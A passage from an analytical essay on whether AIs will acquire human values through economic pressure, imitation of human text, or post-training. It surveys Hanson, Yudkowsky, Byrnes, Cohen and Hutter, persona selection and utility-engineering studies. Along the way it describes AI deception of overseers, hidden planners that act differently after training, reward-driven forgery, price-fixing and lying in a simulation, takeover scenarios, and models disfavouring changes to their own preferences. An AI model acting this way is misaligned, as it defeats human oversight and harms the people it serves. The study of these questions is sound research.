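The logarithms mean that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, and that having none of a good is ruinous. The best division is 10 units of each good, which gives $V=3\ln 10\approx 6.9$. Suppose an AI with the same values, except that it gives $c$ a weight of $w$, divides the resources instead. It maximises $\ln a+\ln b+w\ln c$, so it spends $30/(2+w)$ on each of $a$ and $b$, and $30w/(2+w)$ on $c$. The last column below shows how many units people would need to do equally well if they divided the resources themselves.

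| AI's weight on $c$ | Units for $a$ and $b$, each | Units for $c$ | Value to humans | Equivalent units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 6.8 | 28.6 |
| 0.05 | 14.6 | 0.73 | 5.1 | 16.2 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 0.15 | 3.5 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 15 | 0 | falls without limit | 0 |

If an AI cares about $c$ half as much as we do, we lose very little. If it gives $c$ a weight of 0.05, we lose the equivalent of nearly half our resources, which is bad but not the total loss Yudkowsky describes. That happens only if the AI gives $c$ no weight at all. On these numbers, an AI that cares slightly about everything we value is far better for us than one that cares fully about most of it and ignores the rest.

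The result depends on the logarithms, which make every good indispensable. If we replace them with square roots, the goods can partly substitute for one another. An even division is then worth about 9.5, and an AI that ignores $c$ completely still achieves 7.7. People disagree about the ethical question of whether boredom or contact with reality is more like the logarithm or the square root.

The calculation also gives one optimiser control of all 30 units, with nobody able to correct it. Suppose instead that people keep 6 units and an AI with no interest in $c$ controls the other 24. The AI spends 12 on each of $a$ and $b$, people spend their 6 on $c$, and the value to humans is about 6.8, almost as high as if they had controlled everything. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the related point that an agent can relentlessly pursue one goal only if it gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage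 over everyone else. This supports Hanson's case, since he expects many competing AIs and secure property. But it works only if people can buy $c$ for themselves and keep their 6 units. Carlsmith doubts that they would keep them if AIs had most of the hard power.

The closest Carlsmith finds to a general argument behind the fragility of value is "extremal Goodhart". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In the extremal version, two sets of values agree fairly well over a limited range of options but diverge when a powerful agent searches a much larger range for whatever scores highest. In the three-goods example, suppose a law requires at least 8 units of each good. The AI with no interest in $c$ will then choose 11, 11 and 8, which gives humans a value of 6.88, compared with the best possible 6.91. Anyone watching would think the AI shared their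 values, but if the legal requirement lapsed, the AI would stop providing $c$ altogether. Jobs restrict an AI's options in much the same way.

Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight. Its defenders still need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down, and he credits Grace with observing that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different. He is more interested in the fact that the argument seems to apply to people too. Some of his friends would happily accept endlessly repeated bliss, or a life of perfect experiences inside a machine, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning they are little better than paperclip maximisers. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, also agree on most everyday matters with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Carlsmith suggests that if each had unlimited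 power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it.

He imagines someone following this reasoning until they trust only their present self. He doesn't hold that view, and thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But if small differences in values ruin the future, most people fail the good-future standard, and it is odd to hold that failure against AIs in particular. If small differences don't ruin it, AIs within the human range might well be close enough. Yudkowsky's side would then need to show that AIs will fall outside that range, and Hanson's side that they will fall inside it. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, and no one has established how much of that similarity they need in order to agree on values.

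One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that the details of our values matter much. He noted that the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions with a function of 8,000 parts. If its programmers lost them, they could build an equally good function by knowing that the aim was to win at chess. He regarded human values as implementation details of the same kind. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had found joy and meaning in those 8,000 parts, whether or not they won games, losing them would be a horrible disaster for it. The reply seems right to me, because people who love music don't love it for whatever evolutionary purpose it once served. But it counts against the top of Hanson's ladder and doesn't rule out every step above the bottom.

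### Getting along without shared values

Perhaps AIs don't need to share our values to live with us. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, argue that human societies manage without much agreement on values. On this theory, people mostly need each other to behave in ways that suit the situation. We behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and we show approval or disapproval when others get it right or wrong. Among strangers, a norm exists when many people habitually approve or disapprove of a behaviour. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, while others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

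Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that people in a society share some deep objective and disagree only because they misunderstand it. They particularly object to Yudkowsky's proposal that a friendly superintelligence should pursue what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. They doubt that this would resolve all our moral disagreements. If they are right, there may be no single set of "our lights" by which to judge the future, which is a problem for the good-future standard regardless of AI.

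Leibo and colleagues also think that earlier writers on AI underestimated how well machines would grasp what suits a situation. In 2016, researchers worried about how to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones. They assumed that a designer would have to write down a reward for cleaning and then somehow add all the constraints of common sense. Today's language models can infer that a phone probably belongs to someone, and a user can simply tell one to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues compare the failure of such a system to an actor forgetting which part to play.

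This gives Hanson a way around the step from conduct to values. If the purchasing clerk refuses the salesman's kickback only because that is what purchasing clerks do, the hospital still gets the honest purchase it wanted. Humans rely on this kind of norm-following from one another all the time. *Societal and technological progress* (2025), which develops the same framework, treats conventions, norms and institutions as the basis for stable coexistence, and recommends resolving conflicts rather than trying to minimise disagreement. Hanson's preference for law over values is very similar.

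But conduct that people consider appropriate may still be bad. Leibo and colleagues point out that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women take on more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work, partly because others ask them more often and partly because they agree more often. An AI that learned to fit such a workplace would learn to give women more of these tasks. It would behave much as its colleagues did and might even count as having human values, although few of those colleagues would defend the arrangement if someone pointed it out.

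Norms also need people who can enforce them. Leibo and colleagues think a divided society can hold together if those who lose a collective decision still regard the system as legitimate, or if they can't escape its institutions. An AI that followed norms without caring about them would not care whether the system was legitimate, and one with enough hard power could escape. The theory is therefore most reassuring while people can still correct AIs, when they need reassurance least. Leibo and colleagues also warn that norms could develop among machines that mostly talk to each other. If people couldn't show those machines their disapproval, the norms might become "untethered from human values". The purchasing clerk could then be polite to every supplier's AI and follow all the customs of their trade, even if those customs had come to include overcharging hospitals.

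## How people come to share values, and whether AIs could do so in the same way

Hanson's third premise is that steady pressure will give AIs our values, as it does children. A four-year-old whose parents make her share her biscuits may at first share only when they are in the room, but a few years later she often shares when nobody is watching and would feel ashamed not to.

But pressure doesn't produce values in every learner. A cat that is scolded for sleeping on the table usually still sleeps there when the family is out. Hanson's comparison holds only if children bring nothing to their upbringing that AIs lack, or if AIs have some substitute for what children bring.

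### The wish for approval

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's innate drives, thinks an innate social reward is essential to how children come to share values. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he describes the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of built-in rewards and penalties, such as a reward for eating when hungry and a penalty for pain. He adds a social one, which he calls Approval Reward. When we and another person are paying attention to each other, their pleasure rewards us and their displeasure punishes us. Imagining what they would think has the same effect.

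Suppose the girl's grandmother beams when she hands over a biscuit. The next week, alone with her little brother, she pictures her grandmother's face, and sharing feels good again. Byrnes thinks people probably get such signals thousands of times a day, and that the signals lead them to take pride in following norms even when no one is watching and to shun those who break them. He attributes the signals to a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, but these cells are still hypothetical.

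Byrnes contrasts this with an engineer who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would come to want her to notice it following them, rather than become proud of following them, and would deceive her when that worked better. The robot's reward depends only on what the engineer sees, whereas the child's depends on what the child is thinking, including how she pictures herself.

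Byrnes argues that this matters because it changes what an agent gets out of wanting something. Usually, wanting X helps an agent only because it may then get X. Such an agent has no reason to care which desires it has, except when they help it get what it already wants. But if the agent's own thoughts can trigger the reward, wanting the right things can feel good in itself. That is how a person can dislike homework and wish she liked it. Byrnes thinks the desires we endorse in ourselves are roughly those that would impress our friends and idols if they could read our minds.

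If he is right, the hospital's purchasing clerk is in the same position as the robot. A forged quote scores as well as a real one, and the score doesn't depend on whether the clerk thinks of itself as a cheat while forging the quote.

Sociopaths offer a rough check on Hanson's premise. Byrnes thinks their Approval Reward is very weak, along with the related reward for other people's happiness. They go to the same schools as everyone else and face the same punishments, so if social pressure were enough to instill values, they should end up with the same ones. But many learn only how to behave. Byrnes says one of them is a former boss of his who now heads research at a major American university. This is far from a controlled experiment, since the label covers several conditions and sociopaths' childhoods may have differed in other ways. Still, it is some evidence that a person can do well under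 social pressure without adopting the values behind it.

Even ordinary children don't simply absorb the values of whoever pressures them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes two ways a girl might come to take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses. The cool older kids at school may be into them, or she may love the films so much that this love becomes part of how she sees herself. Neither way involves a teacher giving marks. A company that scores its AI's work is much like that teacher, and Hanson gives no reason to think the AI would admire the company or its customers.

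Psychologists disagree about how much of this people inherit. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the prevailing theory that our genes give us mechanisms specialised for rules about what is allowed or required, and offers a cultural explanation instead. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list rival theories that appeal to anything from dedicated adaptations to reinforcement learning and the reduction of prediction errors. If children learned norms mainly through those last two processes, Hanson's comparison would look much better, because developers train language models in roughly those ways. But Heyes's view doesn't rule out Byrnes's, because a child could be born without mechanisms specialised for rules and still have an innate desire to be liked.

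Hanson's own history of values also suggests that people keep older inclinations beneath the values they adopt under pressure. In his conversation with Katja Grace, as Lantz paraphrases it, he says that humans once had "forager values" and took on "farmer values" when their circumstances changed. As people have grown richer over the past few centuries, the pressures behind farmer values have eased, and people have partly returned to forager values. They still accept hierarchy and obedience at work, but at home they prefer democracy, travel and art. So thousands of years of farming didn't make farmer values permanent. People had older inclinations to return to, and it is unclear what an AI would return to if the pressure on it eased.

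### Imitation as a substitute for instinct

Byrnes expects that whether an AI has Approval Reward will depend on how engineers build it. He isn't surprised that language models behave to some extent as if they had it, because they learn largely by imitating people, who do have it. Many people find this hopeful, but pessimists reply that the resemblance is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't think language models can lead to artificial general intelligence, the far more capable kind of AI he worries about.

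That reason for staying out is weaker here. Hanson's claim is about early AIs, and the agents now completing freelance projects are language models. They learn to write as people do, including people who are honest when no one is looking, before they face pressure to behave well. A company that rewards honest answers may therefore strengthen a character the model can already enact, while the engineer with the button has to build the robot's habits from nothing. If so, imitation could give a language model some of what instinct gives a child.

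It is unclear how much of people's values a model could pick up by copying them. The girl shares her biscuits because she enjoys her grandmother's approval, or later because she is proud of being generous. A model that copies what she says and does might copy the generosity along with whatever produces it, or might learn only when a generous remark is likely. Later training can also undo what the model copied. The more an agent's conduct is shaped by scores on finished work, the more it resembles the robot with the secret button.

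Byrnes expects AIs that learn mainly by reinforcement to have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately write it in. Nobody knows how to do that yet. Researchers in the field almost always reward outward behaviour, and a company might not do the extra work if its competitors didn't. He doesn't think Approval Reward can fit into the design of a third kind of AI, such as the paperclip maximiser, that picks whatever action best serves a fixed goal.

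Copying the human reward exactly might not be enough to give an AI human values. Byrnes points out that our social instincts have always worked together with a human body, culture and pace of growing up. He thinks people recognise each other partly through inborn responses to faces, ways of walking, the sounds of speech and soft touch. These responses reliably include our families and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about whether flies count. An AI with slightly different responses might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, or care as little about humans as we do about bacteria.

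### What keeps people honest

Hanson says in Quillette that threats do more than ingrained morality to keep people within the law. That view is in tension with his premise about children. If upbringing leaves people with values too weak to keep the peace, AIs that acquired our values in the same way would presumably need policing too. Hanson can accept this, since he relies mainly on law anyway, but it makes the premise less comforting to anyone who worries about AIs too strong to police.

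Byrnes gives morality a much larger role. He estimates that about 99% of people are "intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms". To show how much we depend on this, he imagines designing a government on the assumption that anyone might be a thief or a traitor. Someone has to count the votes, and someone else has to make sure the counters don't take bribes. The people with physical access to weapons might agree to set their own taxes to zero. He doesn't believe checks and balances alone could solve these problems, and notes that a good constitution doesn't turn a deeply corrupt country into Switzerland. He thinks our institutions work because most officials are honest and will go to some trouble to catch those who aren't. He expects none of the advanced AIs he has in mind to share this motive by default.

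This part of Byrnes's argument grew out of an online exchange with Matthew Barnett, who took nearly the opposite view. Barnett thinks people seldom scheme against one another because societies have learned to punish scheming, so it seldom benefits the schemer. When it does, it spreads, as happened when students began using ChatGPT to cheat. He thinks inborn human motives are fairly basic, such as preferring a warm room to a cold one. He says people adopted property rights and contracts because they were useful, and only later came to care about respecting them. He therefore expects rational AIs to adopt similar motives when they face similar problems.

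The cheating students fit either explanation, because Byrnes could say that they cheat when their friends don't think less of them for it. Barnett's history of property is also compatible with an inborn wish for approval. Culture may determine which rules people take pride in, while the capacity for pride comes from our biology. An AI without that capacity would still have reason to keep its contracts as long as it benefited from doing so. But to predict that it would come to care about them, Barnett needs to explain how that happens in a mind that has never wanted anyone's approval.

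Byrnes himself isn't sure that wanting approval would keep a very powerful AI honest. His 2026 notes present his doubts as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to be dishonest, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A vastly more capable AI could think of lies that nobody could detect, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist answers that people do start behaving badly when they have no social contact or hold unchecked power over others. The optimist isn't sure how general this is, and cites Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, who held plenty of power for 30 years but stayed "pretty sane and humble".

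Most children grow up to live among equals who can catch them misbehaving. People could also catch early AIs misbehaving, so the pessimist's worry is mainly about later, stronger ones.

### What trade does to people's values

Economists and anthropologists have tested whether people treat strangers fairly, and whether this depends on how much they live by trade. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous partner. If the partner rejects the offer, both get nothing. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd, Bowles and colleagues, 2001) reported results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

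Two features of the societies, how much people relied on markets and how much they gained by cooperating outside the family, accounted for about 68% of the variation between them. Individual differences such as wealth or age explained little. This suggests that players were applying their community's customs, and that people don't each learn fairness separately from their own dealings.

But a generous offer in this game can be entirely selfish. Suppose the sum is 100, and you are sure your partner would accept an even split but think there is only a 50% chance they would accept 20. Offering 50 leaves you with 50, while offering 20 leaves you with 80 half the time, or 40 on average, so you would offer half even if you cared nothing for your partner.

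The dictator game removes that motive, because the partner has to take whatever the first player gives. Henrich, Ensminger, McElreath and colleagues included it in a second set of games, played for about a day's wage in 15 populations (*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, 2010). This time they measured reliance on markets by the share of calories that households bought. Average gifts ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half, and populations that bought more of their food tended to give more. They estimated that moving from a subsistence society with a local religion to a fully market-dependent one with a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, would raise gifts by over 20 percentage points.

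These gifts count against the view that only threats keep people decent, although a player may have wanted the researcher's approval. They are also some of Hanson's best evidence, because people who live by trade treat strangers more fairly even when it costs them money. But it is uncertain whether markets make people fairer or fair dealing with strangers allows markets to grow.

In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that those with money and trade between communities had more stories about helping others, trust, guilt and moral rules that apply to everyone. He then compared neighbouring groups, and looked at groups that had more reason to trade because they lived near old trade routes or in ecologically varied areas. He concluded that markets had partly shaped morals, but called the evidence tentative. Folklore is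 also an imperfect measure of morals, because people may tell many stories about guilt without feeling much of it.

Falk and Szech (2013) came to a gloomier conclusion in *Morals and Markets*. They let participants decide whether a laboratory mouse would live. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed. A participant deciding alone could take 10 euros and have the mouse killed, or refuse the money and save it, and about 46% took the money. In another version, a seller responsible for a mouse bargained with a buyer over 20 euros, and if they made a deal, the mouse died. About 72% of sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was about 76%.

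The traders had ten rounds to make a deal, whereas the people deciding alone chose once. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2023) reproduced the original pattern but found that repetition explained it, since people who decided alone repeatedly also became less moral. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave worse, and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. On average competition had a small harmful effect, but the results varied so much between designs that no single experiment, including the one with mice, can settle the question.

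Henrich's and Enke's findings concern whole societies over long periods, so they are compatible with any harm that trading does in a single session. The victims also differ, because the mouse, unlike a possible trading partner, had nothing to trade. A trader who treats strangers fairly can expect more of them to deal with her, so fairness towards possible partners may become a custom and then a value. If AIs learned their morals from commerce in this way, their customers would have more reason to expect fair treatment than people who had nothing to offer them.

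It is doubtful that AIs would learn morals from commerce at all, because every participant in these studies was human. Even the least generous populations gave a stranger about a quarter of the money. Trade may have made them more generous or extended their generosity to more people, but these experiments can't show that trade could create generosity in a mind that had none.

If a program learns the dictator game from scratch and scores a point for every unit of money it keeps, training pushes it towards giving nothing. If its partners can remember how it treated them and refuse to play again, it will learn to give just enough to keep them playing. When they can no longer refuse, its giving falls back to zero. A language model might well give more, but that generosity would have come from human writing. To find out what commerce adds, researchers could put copies of one model through long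 periods of simulated trade, leave other copies alone, and compare how both treat strangers who can't retaliate.

### Firms

Firms are also a useful test of the analogy, because they fit the economy at least as closely as any AI does and have no innate social motives. A firm survives only if customers buy from it, workers stay and courts don't shut it down. If such pressure were enough to create human values, firms should have them.

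Hanson compares AIs to firms, but mostly to show that we know how to control them. His argument doesn't depend on the firm or the AI caring about anybody. In Quillette, he calls large organisations "superintelligent" because they can do mental work far beyond any individual. He admits that competition sometimes leads them to pollute, or to cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, but says such cases are rare. He expects the worst failures of AIs to resemble managers stealing from a firm's owners, or military coups. Where outsiders might suffer more than the organisation that made the AI, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

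Critics and defenders of business have long disagreed about whether firms should care about others. The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 magazine essay that managers should make as much money as possible for the owners, within the law and ethical custom. The owners could then be generous with their own money. The legal scholar Joel Bakan, in *The Corporation* (2004), compared the self-interest legally expected of a corporation to a psychopath's character. Both men describe an institution that other people have to restrain, though only Bakan thinks this is a serious defect.

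A firm can behave well when tested and badly elsewhere, as Volkswagen did. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test. The cars ran cleanly in the test, but on the road some of them gave off up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. Customers bought the cars and regulators approved them for years before researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Hanson recommends this sort of testing in unusual conditions, and here it worked, though late, on a firm that had shown little concern for clean air when it thought nobody was measuring.

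One scandal is weak evidence about firms in general, and many firms treat people decently when they could get away with less. But firms are made up of people, who bring their own values to work. Somebody has to forge the quote or write the software, and that employee may refuse if she would be ashamed to tell her children about it. A hospital that replaced its purchasing staff with AI clerks would lose that protection unless the clerks had their own reasons to refuse.

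## What training on human text contributes

A company could in principle train a purchasing clerk without any human writing. The company would start with a network of random weights, put it in the simulated hospital, and reward successful orders until the network outperformed every human buyer. Networks trained this way, with no human games to learn from, have become superhuman at chess and Go, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic note in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). A clerk trained like this might fit its job perfectly, but few people would expect it to care about the patients.

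Real AI clerks learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them for a job. If they turn out to share some of our values, those values may come from the writing rather than the job. Hanson's inference would then have to be that AIs trained on human text may acquire something like human values from it, and that training for a job may preserve or erode those values. Economic fit would still matter indirectly, because companies use human text to get capable workers. But if companies found a cheaper way to get such workers, they would have no commercial reason to keep using the text that made AIs similar to us.

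### Values in writing

Nobody is born with a concept of justice or charity. Societies developed such values over many generations, partly because groups that cooperate and punish cheats do better than groups that don't. They pass these values on largely in words, through stories, laws, sermons and advice to children. A language model can therefore learn them from words, as children learn many of them. Its engineers wouldn't have to reproduce the inborn wish for approval that Byrnes describes, and they would probably want to leave out some other inborn human drives.

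Training on human text explains well how an AI could learn what justice is, but not why it would want justice. A child who hears a story about sharing already wants people to like her, while an AI trained on the same story only has to predict its words.

### What a good imitator would do

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, avoid this difficulty by arguing about how a very advanced system trained only to imitate people would act. They write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who had it would accept everyone's extinction. A system that took control and let humanity die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Because training pushes the system to be indistinguishable from people, they argue, it also makes such a catastrophe less likely.

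In much of their paper, Cohen and Hutter respond to scenarios in which an imitator goes wrong. In one, the system concludes that the text so far is from a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues it by taking over the world. They reply that human novelists don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of one would only describe a takeover. In another, a planner hidden inside the network imitates people well during training so it can pursue its own aims later. They reply that such a planner would have nothing to do in training except approve the output of the part that does the imitating, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They don't claim that this settles the matter.

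Their first premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody has been able to control all of humanity, so the fact that nobody has done it doesn't show that people would decline the chance. Many people pursue wealth and power as far as they can. The premise about extinction is stronger, but it doesn't rule out tyranny.

A bigger problem is that the argument applies only to models that purely imitate humans, while companies want AI workers that do more than imitate. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to believe that pure imitation would give a model abilities beyond those of the humans it copies. A hospital would prefer an AI clerk that is better than any human it could hire, so developers add reinforcement learning.

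Cohen and Hutter themselves worry about this combination. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues describe today's leading language models as reinforcement learners that developers tie to a purely predictive network. Training rewards the model for success but penalises it for straying from what the predictive network would do. If that network gives an action probability $p$, and the action earns reward $r$, the ideal result of such training is a model that takes the action with a probability proportional to

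$$p\,e^{r/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a forged quote earns the clerk a reward of 1, honest work on a difficult order earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward then multiplies the odds of forgery by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In a familiar kind of office, the predictive network might assign forgery a probability of one in a million, and the trained clerk would forge about 2% of the time. In an unfamiliar one, where the network's predictions of what a person would do are less certain, it might assign forgery a probability of one in a hundred, and the trained clerk would forge more than 99% of the time.

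Cohen and colleagues argue that the tie to human text becomes unreliable in advanced agents because a predictor has to allow for unlikely actions in uncertain settings, and reinforcement learning exploits this. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. Without something like that, human text restrains an agent least in situations that people have written little about.

### Choosing a character

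Marks and colleagues are more hopeful about what happens to a model after pretraining. They begin with a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. An Anthropic model that had only been pretrained continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. They compare the network to an author with an enormous cast of characters, and think post-training mainly selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They call this idea the persona selection model and credit earlier writers with it.

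On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. When raters reward the purchasing clerk for refusing to split an order, the network shifts towards an honest character, who would also refuse to forge quotes. This would explain how pressure on conduct could shape values, which is Hanson's third premise. But the mechanism depends on people having written about honest clerks. It can also make a model worse, as when training it to write insecure code leads it to express a wish to harm people. A human-like character may also be a bad one. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize a business's profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, as many businesspeople in novels and newspapers do.

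Some of the evidence comes from behaviour that no company would have had reason to train. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, developers deliberately train some human-like behaviour, such as responding warmly, but the claim about the blazer is harder to explain that way. An experiment by Berglund and colleagues showed that describing a character can be enough to change how a model plays it. They trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although they had never shown it an example of doing so.

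Studies of networks' internal activity also suggest that post-training works largely with what a model has already learned from text. A trait such as sycophancy corresponds to a direction in that activity, and amplifying activity in that direction makes the model more sycophantic. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such directions form early in pretraining, and that directions identified at that stage still steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content as accurately in the activity of models that had only been pretrained as in that of finished assistants.

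The effects of pretraining text and post-training may also depend on each other. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained a model on text about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, it scored 52.1% on a test of whether it followed the intended principles, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training designed to bring the persona out. So a model can learn a character from text without yet acting like it, and a company's later training determines how much of that character shows.

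Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, an alien agent plays the Assistant and could stop. At the other, the network has no aims of its own and merely simulates the Assistant. In one experiment, they wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide whether Claude got a task it liked or one it disliked, and had the model continue the message. In one example, the model gave the result that led to the task Claude liked 88% of the time, and the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained version typically gave about even odds. This is awkward for a simple version of either view, because the Assistant's preferences somehow affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

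### Knowing a concept and caring about it

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training on human data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, but they think it doesn't help much. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, on the website for their book, they write that AIs have learned facts about words like "love" and "kindness" because those facts help predict the next word, and that this doesn't mean the AIs will pursue what we mean by those words. They point to AIs that have read a great deal about kindness but seem to behave in ways that keep psychotic people psychotic.

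They also argue that partial success wouldn't save us. Some drives loosely related to human concepts might survive in a superintelligent AI, but most ways of caring about something we value would still end badly for us. They compare this to a million monkeys at typewriters, who won't produce Shakespeare's collected works. Asking for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typos improves the monkeys' chances astronomically, but the chances are still hopeless.

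Knowing about human values is different from caring about them, so we can't infer what a model wants just from what it has read. This objection is weaker against persona selection. Monkeys hit each key independently, whereas a network trained on human writing learns which traits go together. A character who is honest about money usually also dislikes hurting people, because that is how people tend to be and how authors write them. The experiments on internal directions also show that what a model has learned about a trait can drive its behavior, at least when a researcher amplifies it, which is more than knowing a definition but not the same as caring.

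The point about partial overlap depends on which human values the AI lacks. In the earlier three-goods calculation, an AI that cared a little about everything we value left us far better off than one that ignored a single good. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what an AI would want after it became superintelligent, while Hanson's claim is about early AIs, so they could both be right.

### Asking models what they prefer

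Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent preferences at all. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and told them to choose A or B. After repeating the questions with the options in both orders, they fitted a scale on which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$. The chance that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

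$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes are one unit apart and each has a spread of 1, the model picks the better one about 76% of the time.

A scale of this kind couldn't predict arbitrary answers, but it did predict the models' choices, and it predicted larger models' choices better than smaller ones'. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models also agreed more with one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that they agree because they learned from overlapping text, which would support the case that training on human text shapes models' values. But the companies also post-train their models in similar ways, and this comparison can't separate the two causes.

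Most people would reject some of these preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models generally chose against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is reassuring, but they also chose against outcomes in which someone changed the models' preferences.

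The lives figure needs careful interpretation because Mazeika and colleagues calculated it from fitted curves rather than by asking GPT-4o to make that trade. They fitted a curve for each country, $U(N)=a\ln N+b$, where $N$ is the number of lives, and found where the curves gave equal utility. If both curves have $a=1$, a gap of 2.3 between their values of $b$ gives a rate of ten to one, because $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. The same curves imply that going from 10 lives to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, which hardly anyone would defend as a moral view. GPT-4o's choices may reflect the wording of the options more than any weighing of lives. It may also deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

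The A-or-B format creates another problem, because a model can't call two outcomes equal or refuse to choose. If it tends to answer "A" whatever the options are, swapping their order makes it look indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. This makes it less likely that the rankings come only from the format, although the choices were still hypothetical.

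The preferences may also belong to a character the network plays rather than to the network itself. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate preference scales over 500 tasks for Google's Gemma-3-27B as its default assistant and as each of 15 personas. The personas' preferences differed enough for the researchers to group them into clusters and choose six contrasting ones for further tests. If a hospital instructs its AI clerk to act as a ruthless negotiator, the default assistant's ranking may be a poor guide to the clerk's preferences.

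### Whose answers the models give

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Both sets of answers were converted into scores on ten basic values, such as security, power and benevolence, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Most models differed from every country by more than the two most dissimilar countries differed from each other (0.484 on the paper's measure).

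This doesn't put the models outside the range of individual people, since citizens of one country differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues sorted the respondents into five types. The rarest type, about a tenth of respondents, scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and its average was 0.691 from the average of all respondents. Of the twelve closed-source models listed in the paper, nine were farther away, including GPT-5 at 0.974 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505. Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.608, was closer to the overall human average than this group's average was. On this evidence, some models meet the human-range standard and others probably don't.

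The study also suggests that text alone doesn't determine the values a model expresses. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Tuning made the answers less varied and shifted their average, in a direction that depended on the developer. It moved Alibaba's Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, but moved Meta's earlier Llama models in a considerably different direction. Human writing contains the values of many kinds of people, and companies have a good deal of influence over which of those values their models express.

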